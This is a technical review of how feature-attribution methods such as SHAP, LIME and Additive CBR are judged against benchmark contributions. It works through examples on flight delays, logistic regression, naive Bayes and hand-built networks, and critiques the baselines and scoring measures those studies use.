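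SHAP and LIME were also used to explain XGBoost, whereas the benchmark is supposed to describe the nearest-neighbour model. In 2022, the average errors of the two models differed by 3.34 minutes, so their predictions must have differed by at least that much on average. Ahmed and colleagues suggest the difference between the models as a reason why SHAP's scores were not higher. A low score could mean that SHAP explained XGBoost badly, or that it explained XGBoost well but XGBoost used the features differently from the nearest-neighbour model.

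The 2025 study reduces this problem because the two models' predictions on the test flights are close. The models could still use different features. For example, if two features always rise and fall together in the data, one model can use the first and the other the second.

SHAP and Additive CBR also use different baselines. If the previous leg's delay is a typical 30 minutes, SHAP will give the feature a contribution near zero, while Additive CBR may rank it first. The ranking also depends on how negative contributions are treated. If SHAP gives three features contributions of 5, 1 and −2 minutes, the third ranks second by absolute value but last if the sign is counted. The researchers don't state which order they used in the main text of either paper.

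### Local rankings that resemble the global one

Islam and colleagues say a good benchmark must rank features consistently, meaning that a feature near the top for the whole data set should also be near the top within each cluster. Additive CBR did fairly well, as its top feature overall was also first in three of the six clusters, third in one and fourth in two. XGBoost's importance rankings varied much more, and its top feature overall wasn't first in any cluster.

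Additive CBR has an advantage here because it uses the same weights everywhere. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second feature can outrank the first only if its value is more than 2.3 times as large. A method that returned the global weights for every flight would be perfectly consistent.

It's also doubtful that a benchmark for local explanations should meet this requirement. If a storm closes a runway, the weather should rank first for the affected flights, even if it matters little during the rest of the year.

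XGBoost's inconsistency may have a simpler cause. Islam and colleagues don't explain how they obtained its feature importances for each cluster. If they trained a separate model on each cluster, the importances would reflect only chance patterns, because the delays within a cluster were random. We would then expect the importances to differ between clusters.

### What are the true contributions when the targets are random?

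Islam and colleagues call their synthetic flights ground-truth data, meaning that the clusters preserve patterns of behaviour from the original flights and that a good explanation should reflect those patterns. The data don't include a correct contribution for any feature, and the way the researchers generated the delays makes it hard to say what one would be.

Each synthetic delay depends on the flight's cluster and a random number. Within a cluster, no feature affects the delay. Features matter only because they help identify the cluster.

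Suppose there are two clusters of flights, one with delays of 0 to 10 minutes and one with delays of 20 to 30, and only the previous leg's delay distinguishes them. The best prediction is 5 minutes in the first cluster and 25 in the second. Two flights in the second cluster have previous delays of 35 and 45 minutes, and each has a turnaround of 60 minutes. Compared with a typical flight from the first cluster, the previous delay adds 20 minutes to both predictions, and the turnaround adds nothing.

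| Previous delay | Best prediction | Shapley values (previous delay, turnaround) | Additive CBR (previous delay, turnaround) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 20, 0 | 14.4, 10.6 |
| 45 | 25 | 20, 0 | 15.9, 9.1 |

The last column uses the earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Additive CBR gives more minutes to the longer previous delay, although the extra ten minutes have no effect on the target. It also gives at least 9 minutes to the turnaround, which has no effect at all. (A model with exactly these two clusters would give the turnaround a weight of zero, but the six real clusters differ in many features, so a feature can matter for telling some of them apart and not others.)

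The published errors are consistent with models that learned to recognise the clusters and little else. If the delays in a cluster are spread evenly across a range of width R, the best prediction is the midpoint, with an average error of R/4. A nearest-neighbour model that predicts the average of three random flights from the right cluster has an average error of R/4 + R/36, which is 11% higher. In the test, the nearest-neighbour model's error was 10% higher than XGBoost's.

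The clusters were probably easy to recognise, because the 100 copies of each seed have identical categorical features and differ only by noise in the others. Unless Islam and colleagues put all the copies of a seed in either the training set or the test set, a typical test flight had about 80 near-duplicates in the training set. Two models can then make almost the same predictions while using the features differently, so functional equivalence on these data only weakly supports the benchmark.

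A designer can avoid the problem by choosing the mechanism first. *XAI-Units* (2025), for example, pairs each synthetic data set with a model whose mechanism is already known, so the designers know what contributions to expect.

### The coefficient of quartile variation

Islam and colleagues also compare how much contributions vary with how much feature values vary. They use the coefficient of quartile variation (CQV):

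CQV = (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the data lie. If a feature's quartiles are 20 and 40 minutes, its CQV is 20/60, or 0.33. For each cluster, the researchers calculated the CQV of each feature's values and of its contributions, then plotted one against the other. They reasoned that similar flights should have similar explanations, so a good method's points should lie near the diagonal, where the two CQVs are equal.

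Additive CBR's points lay close to the diagonal, apart from outliers in three clusters. SHAP's and LIME's points were more scattered, though SHAP's were somewhat closer to the diagonal than LIME's. Islam and colleagues take this as evidence that SHAP's contributions follow the data better than LIME's.

Additive CBR's result follows almost entirely from its formula. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant does not change their CQV, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Additive CBR multiplies a feature's values by one weight, which therefore does not affect the CQV, and by a scaling factor for each flight. That factor varies little within a cluster of similar flights, so the contributions have nearly the same CQV as the values.

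For the same reason, the test can't detect wrong weights. If we gave the most important feature the smallest weight and the least important one the largest, the contributions would still be roughly proportional to the feature values, and most of the points would still lie near the diagonal.

Correct contributions can have a CQV far from the feature's own. Consider a linear model in which each minute of previous delay adds half a minute to the prediction. If the average previous delay is 28 minutes, SHAP's contributions for flights at the two quartiles, 20 and 40, are −4 and 6. These are exactly right relative to the average flight, but their CQV is 10/2 = 5, compared with 0.33 for the feature. With an average of 30, the contributions would be −5 and 5, and the CQV would be undefined because they sum to zero. The CQV works best for quantities that are always positive, which SHAP's contributions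 usually aren't.

The random targets cause a similar error. In the two-cluster example, the previous delay's correct contribution is 20 minutes for every flight in the second cluster, so its CQV is zero even though the previous delays themselves vary. An explanation that correctly showed that differences within a cluster don't affect the prediction would miss the diagonal, while Additive CBR would be closer to it because it divides up a difference that doesn't exist.

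The researchers hypothesized that SHAP's contributions would have smaller CQVs than LIME's. A small CQV is a different criterion from closeness to the diagonal. A method that returned the same contributions for every flight would have a CQV of zero, the smallest possible, even if those contributions were wrong.

### The feature-change test

The best evidence in the 2025 study comes from changing features and running XGBoost again. Islam and colleagues multiplied one feature at a time by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and recorded the percentage change in the prediction. For each method, they then compared the average change for the five highest-ranked features with the average for the five lowest-ranked.

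| Source of the ranking | Flights | Top five | Bottom five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost importances | All | 27.0% | 15.7% | 11.3 |
| Additive CBR | All | 27.0% | 15.9% | 11.1 |
| SHAP | All | 27.0% | 16.0% | 11.0 |
| LIME | All | 20.8% | 18.2% | 2.6 |
| SHAP | Cluster 6 | 23.1% | 15.6% | 7.4 |
| LIME | Cluster 6 | 26.0% | 15.8% | 10.1 |

Unlike nDCG and CQV, this test uses the behaviour of the model that SHAP and LIME were explaining. It shows that SHAP's overall ranking separates features with large effects from features with small ones. LIME's does this far less clearly, and its difference of 2.6 points was not statistically significant.

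Within clusters, the two methods were nearly equal. In clusters 1 to 5, SHAP's differences were between 11.2 and 11.4 points and LIME's between 10.2 and 11.3, and in cluster 6 LIME did better. Islam and colleagues had predicted that SHAP would have the larger difference in every cluster. They suggest that LIME did poorly on the whole data set because its designers intended it for local explanations. But the study set out to judge local explanations, and for those the test gives SHAP only a small advantage. They also compare the two methods' p-values, but these test whether each method's top features outperform its own bottom features, not whether SHAP outperforms LIME.

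The same test gives little reason to use Additive CBR as the standard for SHAP. On the whole data set, the rankings from XGBoost's importances, Additive CBR and SHAP did almost equally well. Within clusters, Additive CBR's difference was always 11.3 points, about the same as SHAP's in the first five clusters. Only XGBoost's importances did badly there, as the five features they ranked lowest had more effect than the five they ranked highest in every cluster. If those importances came from models trained on random delays, we might expect this result, because the ranking would be arbitrary.

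The tests on the separate clusters may not be independent. Additive CBR has the same averages and the same test statistic, 3.299, in clusters 2 to 6, which would be very unlikely if each result came from different flights. More likely, the researchers measured each feature's effect on one common set of flights and changed only the choice of features from row to row.

Multiplying the features also makes their apparent effects depend on how they are recorded. A value of zero doesn't change, a previous delay of 5 minutes rises to at most 30, and a turnaround of 60 minutes rises to as much as 360, far outside the normal range. Recording a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would change how far the multiplication moves it. Moving each feature between typical low and high values would compare their effects more fairly.

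Islam and colleagues say LIME did worse because it standardises the features, which they say loses the proportions that matter in regression. Neither study tested this by running LIME with and without standardisation. SHAP and LIME also differ in how they alter the inputs, how they weight the altered copies and whether their contributions must add up to the prediction. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

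## Which models supply benchmark contributions without rescaling?

Some models compute their output as a sum with one term per feature. A researcher can read these terms off the formula, run SHAP and LIME on the same model as if it were a black box, and compare the resulting contributions with the terms. The comparison needs no scaling factor or second model.

### Terms from three simple models

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) took benchmark contributions from logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes. They explained the log-odds because neither model's probability is a sum of feature contributions. The approach also works for linear regression, where the terms add up to the prediction itself.

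| Model | Output that is a sum | Contribution of feature j |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Prediction | wⱼxⱼ |
| Logistic regression | Log-odds | wⱼxⱼ |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Log-odds | ln [ N(xⱼ; μ_c, σ_c) / N(xⱼ; μ_d, σ_d) ] |

Naive Bayes models each feature separately within each class. The Gaussian version does this by fitting a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation for each class. A feature's contribution is the logarithm of the curve's height at the observed value for the class being explained, minus the same logarithm for the other class. The contribution is positive if the value is more typical of the class being explained. Adding the contributions to the logarithm of the classes' prior odds gives the log-odds.

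For example, suppose 20% of borrowers default. Defaulters have an average debt score of 2 and an average application score of 1, while other borrowers average 0 on both. Within each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 1. A borrower with a debt score of 2 and an application score of 0 gets a debt term of 2 and an application term of −0.5. The overall odds of default contribute ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the borrower's log-odds are 0.11 and the probability of default is 53%.

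Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared these terms with LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 public data sets. Permutation importance replaces one feature's value with the values from the other cases and averages the change in the output. The researchers ranked features by the absolute value of their contributions and compared the rankings mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other.

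| Average rank correlation | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The results varied widely between data sets. For logistic regression, SHAP scored 0.90 on data about banknotes and −0.30 on data about insurance.

The winner also depended on the measure. LIME came first by a measure based on straight-line distance and by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists and ignores their overall size. Cosine similarity can disagree with rank correlation. If the true contributions are 10, 1 and 0.9, an explanation of 10, 0.9 and 1 has almost perfect cosine similarity but a rank correlation of only 0.5, while 1, 0.9 and 0.8 has a perfect rank correlation but a cosine similarity of 0.74. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation because people usually see explanations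 as ranked lists.

The group later extended the study to 40 data sets and added linear regression. LIME and SHAP met the group's standard of accuracy for linear regression on every data set, but still failed on many data sets for the two classifiers. This difference is odd because the log-odds of a two-class logistic regression are also a linear function. SHAP and LIME use only a model's inputs and outputs, so the task is the same in both cases.

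### Two methods that should have tied

Permutation importance and SHAP give the same contributions for an additive function, apart from the sign. Replacing xⱼ with another case's value changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by wⱼ times the difference between the new value and xⱼ. The average change over all replacement cases is wⱼ(meanⱼ − xⱼ), while SHAP's contribution is wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ). The same argument works for naive Bayes, with its terms in place of wⱼxⱼ.

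Because the study ignored signs, the two methods should have had equal scores on every two-class data set. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that permutation importance did better and had no explanation. The gap must come from how the study ran the methods, not from their definitions. For example, SHAP may have used different reference data, or Kernel SHAP may have dropped features with small contributions, which some of its settings allow.

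### When a correct explanation gets a low score

The benchmark term wⱼxⱼ measures a feature from zero, while SHAP measures it from the feature's mean. Consider a linear model of flight delays with two features:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Mean | Weight × value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous delay | 0.5 | 30 | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| Turnaround | −0.1 | 60 | 90 | −6 | 3 |

SHAP's contributions are exactly right relative to the average flight. This flight's previous delay is typical, but its turnaround is unusually short, so SHAP ranks turnaround above previous delay. The benchmark ranks them in the opposite order, so SHAP's rank correlation with it is −1.

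Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues argue that their terms are the true ones because the model uses no other decomposition, but the terms are fixed only up to a constant. If we record turnaround as minutes above 50, its term changes from −6 to −1 and the model's intercept falls by 5, but every prediction stays the same. Additive CBR is more sensitive to such shifts, because moving one feature's zero point also changes the other features' contributions.

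The study avoided part of the problem by standardising numerical features, which gives them a mean of zero, but it coded categories as columns of zeros and ones, whose means are not zero. Suppose 30% of flights leave from one airport, and its column has a weight of 2. For a flight from elsewhere, the benchmark gives the column a contribution of 0, while SHAP gives it 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues say additive explanations give no contribution to features with a value of zero. But in Lundberg and Lee's formula, a zero means the feature is absent, not that its recorded value is zero.

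The mismatch also explains a result that the researchers left as an open question. They repeated the test with two other ways of preparing the numerical features, which hardly changed the models' accuracy. For permutation importance, the average rank correlations were:

| Preparation | Where zero lies | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Mean | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Robust scaling | Median | 0.30 | 0.63 |
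| Scaling from 0 to 1 | Minimum | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Permutation importance measures from the mean, so for logistic regression it agrees less with the benchmark as zero moves away from the mean. SHAP's scores for logistic regression (0.40, 0.62 and 0.40) don't follow this pattern, which is further evidence that SHAP's settings differed from those of permutation importance. Naive Bayes terms don't depend on where zero lies, because shifting a feature shifts its bell curves by the same amount.

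Even established attribution methods often correlate weakly with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline.

### Naive Bayes terms and Shapley values

Naive Bayes terms also have a baseline of their own. A term is zero when the feature's value is equally likely in both classes, which need not be the average case. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* gives the exact relation for two classes:

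φⱼ = λⱼ − average of λⱼ

Here λⱼ is the naive Bayes term, φⱼ is the Shapley value, and the average is over the reference population. (The classifier in that paper also multiplies each term by a weight and sorts numerical features into intervals instead of fitting bell curves.) In the borrower example, the average terms are −1.2 for the debt score and −0.3 for the application score.

| Debt score, application score | Naive Bayes terms | Shapley values |
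|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2, −0.5 | 3.2, −0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0, −0.5 | 1.2, −0.2 |

For the second borrower, the application score has the larger naive Bayes term but the debt score has the larger Shapley value, so a perfect SHAP explanation would again get a rank correlation of −1. Subtracting the average terms before scoring would correct this.

The paper mainly concerns distances between cases. The shift is the same for every case, so it cancels when we subtract one case's terms from another's. The distance between two cases is therefore the same whether we use their naive Bayes terms or their Shapley values. With more than two classes, this holds only if we keep a separate list of contributions for each class.

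The researchers then used this distance in a nearest-neighbour classifier. On 12 data sets, copying the class of the nearest case was right 83.1% of the time on average, compared with 82.6% and 82.3% for two older distances. None of the differences was statistically significant at the 1% level. The contributions to the naive Bayes log-odds determine which past cases this classifier finds, but they don't divide its prediction among the features.

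### Models that are sums of effects

A benchmark with one term per feature can't include interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, allow terms that use several features:

F(x) = f₁(x_D₁) + f₂(x_D₂) + … + f_m(x_Dₘ)

Each f is called an effect, and D is the set of features it uses. An effect can be any function, even a small neural network, as long as the model adds the effects together. The contribution of each effect is then known exactly. But SHAP and LIME give one number per feature, so a researcher can't compare them directly with an effect that uses two. An algorithm called MatchEffects deals with this in four steps:

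1. List the model's effects on one side and the explanation's on the other.
2. Draw a line between any two effects on opposite sides that share a feature.
3. Put all effects that are connected, directly or through others, into one group.
4. Within each group, compare the sum of the model's contributions with the sum of the explanation's. If both sides of a group contain the same effects, compare them one by one.

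For example, the model x₁ + x₂x₃ has contributions of 1 and 6 at the input (1, 2, 3). MatchEffects compares the explanation's number for x₁ with 1, and the sum of its numbers for x₂ and x₃ with 6. Explanations of (1, 3, 3) and (1, 10, −4) both get a perfect score, because the test doesn't measure how a method splits an interaction between features.

Large groups make the test easier to pass. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, shared features connect all the effects, so the comparison only tests whether the contributions add up to the prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the effects match. For each line, they divide the number of features the two effects share by the number that appear in at least one of them, then average the results within each group and across groups. For x₁ + x₂x₃, the first group scores 1 and the second 1/2, so the average is 0.75.

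Unlike Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, Carmichael and Scheirer correct for SHAP's baseline. They calculate each effect's average contribution from SHAP's reference data and add it to SHAP's value. In the flight example, the averages are 14 and −9 minutes, so SHAP's 1 and 3 become 15 and −6, which match the benchmark. For LIME, they convert the coefficients back to the original units and multiply them by the feature values. They criticise earlier studies for using regression coefficients as the truth, since a coefficient is not a contribution.

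### What the comparison of effects found

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some of them unused, and with interactions of up to three features. They tested five methods:

- LIME
- Kernel SHAP
- SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features
- partial dependence, which averages the model's output over the data with one feature held fixed
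- MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to cases that a set of decision trees treats as similar

Errors grew for all five methods as the formulas gained features and interactions. SHAP had the smallest errors and produced explanations for 91% of the formulas. LIME produced them for 39%, and often failed when its altered inputs fell outside a formula's valid range. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because the large formulas it could explain were simpler ones.

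The same researchers also trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits. The table gives the average cosine distance from the true contributions, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), the short version of the study, reports the same figures.

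| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices, networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending, curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| Reoffending, networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit, curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
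| Credit, networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

One network for predicting Boston house prices used the share of Black residents in each town as a feature. The typical error in that feature's estimated contributions, relative to the spread of its true contributions, was 0.13 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. LIME recovered only the average contribution, and MAPLE missed the effect altogether. Someone using either of these two methods to check the network for racial bias could have concluded that it had little.

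SHAP's near-perfect scores are largely due to the test's design. Because the Shapley value is linear, an effect contributes nothing to the Shapley values of features it doesn't use. By completeness, the Shapley values within a group sum to the group's contribution minus its average. Once the researchers add the average back, an exact SHAP calculation has zero error, no matter how strongly the features within a group interact. The test therefore measures how well Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, and doesn't show that Shapley values are the best way to divide an interaction.

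This also suggests a more likely cause of SHAP's errors on the synthetic formulas: the number of possible feature sets grows much faster than the number a calculation can sample. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the methods' failures to assumptions such as independent features and local linearity. But they generated the features independently, and exact Shapley values do not need local linearity.

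SHAPR's larger errors on real data may be partly due to how it defines a missing feature. It fills in missing features using their relation to the present ones, so it can assign a contribution to a feature that the model never uses.

### The blame problem

If SHAP scores badly on a benchmark, the cause may be SHAP or the model it explained. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this uncertainty the blame problem.

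One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that recognises a bird. LIME gives high scores to the bird's body, but when a researcher tests this explanation by blanking out the body, the classifier still predicts a bird. LIME may have been right about the original image despite this result, because the classifier may behave unreliably on images with large blank areas.

Synthetic data have a similar weakness. A researcher can generate labels from a known rule, but a model trained on those labels may learn another rule that works nearly as well. An explanation that describes the model correctly will then differ from the benchmark. Akhavan Rahnama finds the same uncertainty in tests that scramble a model's weights and in tests that compare explanations with human reasoning. The flight studies had a related problem because they took the benchmark from a different model than the one SHAP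 and LIME explained.

Akhavan Rahnama argues that only benchmarks taken from interpretable models avoid the problem, because the true contributions come from the model being explained. The model is then no longer a possible cause of a low score, but the benchmark still is, as in the flight example, where the rank correlation is −1.

Success on a simple model may not carry over to a complex one. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues treat their test as a sanity check: a method that fails on a simple model is unlikely to work on a complex one, but a method that passes may still fail there. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise say that their framework can be used to identify poor methods, but not to prove that a method is faithful for all models.

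Additive models also can't distinguish methods that differ only in how they handle interactions. With a fixed baseline, SHAP, integrated gradients and replacing one feature at a time all give the same contributions for an additive model, so a benchmark without interactions would give all three perfect scores. But for the model 2ab, where the features interact, the contributions can differ. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, SHAP gives each feature a contribution of 1, while replacing one feature at a time gives each a contribution of 2.

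### Models built by hand

Another way to avoid the blame problem is to set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. *XAI-Units* provides small networks of this kind, each with one type of behaviour, together with matching synthetic data. The true contributions are usually the changes in output when features return to a baseline of zero. Lower scores are better in the table, which gives mean squared errors:

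| Behaviour | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |

In the interaction test, a category c sets the weight on a number x, for example 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. The benchmark adds c first, which changes nothing while x is zero, and then x, which adds 6. The "true" contributions are 6 for x and 0 for c. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives 4 for x and 2 for c. An exact Shapley calculation counts as wrong only because the benchmark uses a single order.

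The cancellation test uses the opposite order. If x alone would add 6 and c cancels it, the benchmark gives 6 to x and −6 to c, while the Shapley values are 3 and −3. Integrated gradients can give both features zero if the network's slope is zero along the path. Knowing every weight in a network doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between their results means that at least one of them had a large estimation error.

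Another test concerns features for which a value of zero is informative, such as heart rate. The paper says a good method should give such a feature a nonzero contribution when its value is zero. But the paper's formula for the true contribution compares the model's output with its output when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that is already zero gets a true contribution of zero.

Hand-built models are good at exposing software errors. On a test with irrelevant features, DeepLIFT should have had an error of zero, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had an error of 62.9. Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

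*XAI-Units* also includes trained networks for comparison, but with these it is again hard to tell whether an error comes from the attribution method or the network. On the interaction test, the error of integrated gradients rose from 0 to 0.084 when a trained network replaced the hand-built one. The trained network predicted less accurately, so part of the increase may come from what it had learned. For language models, the benchmark uses a model trained to give a fixed reply whenever a rare word appears. The researchers know which word should get the credit, but not how much.

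*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) instead uses synthetic data sets with known distributions, so researchers can efficiently calculate the average output given the features that are present. They can then compute Shapley values by filling in missing features from cases that match on the present ones. This benchmark would favour SHAPR's definition of a missing feature over Kernel SHAP's.

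### Comparing the benchmarks

| Source of the benchmark | Known exactly | Assumed | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | Each feature's term, up to a constant | The explanation uses the same baseline | Linear and logistic regression, naive Bayes |
| Carmichael and Scheirer | Each effect's contribution | Group totals are a sufficient test | Any sum of separate effects |
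| *XAI-Units*, hand-built networks | Every weight | A baseline, and an order for joint effects | Small networks with one behaviour each |
| *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* | The distribution of the data | Matching cases are the right way to fill in missing features | Models trained on the synthetic data |
| Additive CBR | The prediction and the global weights | Value times weight gives the right shares | Models with one importance per feature |

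The first four benchmarks contain choices that can make a correct explanation look wrong, but a researcher can state those choices and adjust for them. For example, subtracting each term's average puts the first benchmark on SHAP's baseline. A researcher can't correct Additive CBR's assumption this way, because the nearest-neighbour model has no terms to compare the shares with.

For flight delays, the closest substitute would be a generalized additive model trained on the same records. Its curves would give each feature's contribution in minutes, and SHAP and LIME could explain that model directly. This would test whether the two methods recover known contributions on realistic data with 42 features, but not how well they explain XGBoost, whose trees combine features in ways the additive model leaves out.
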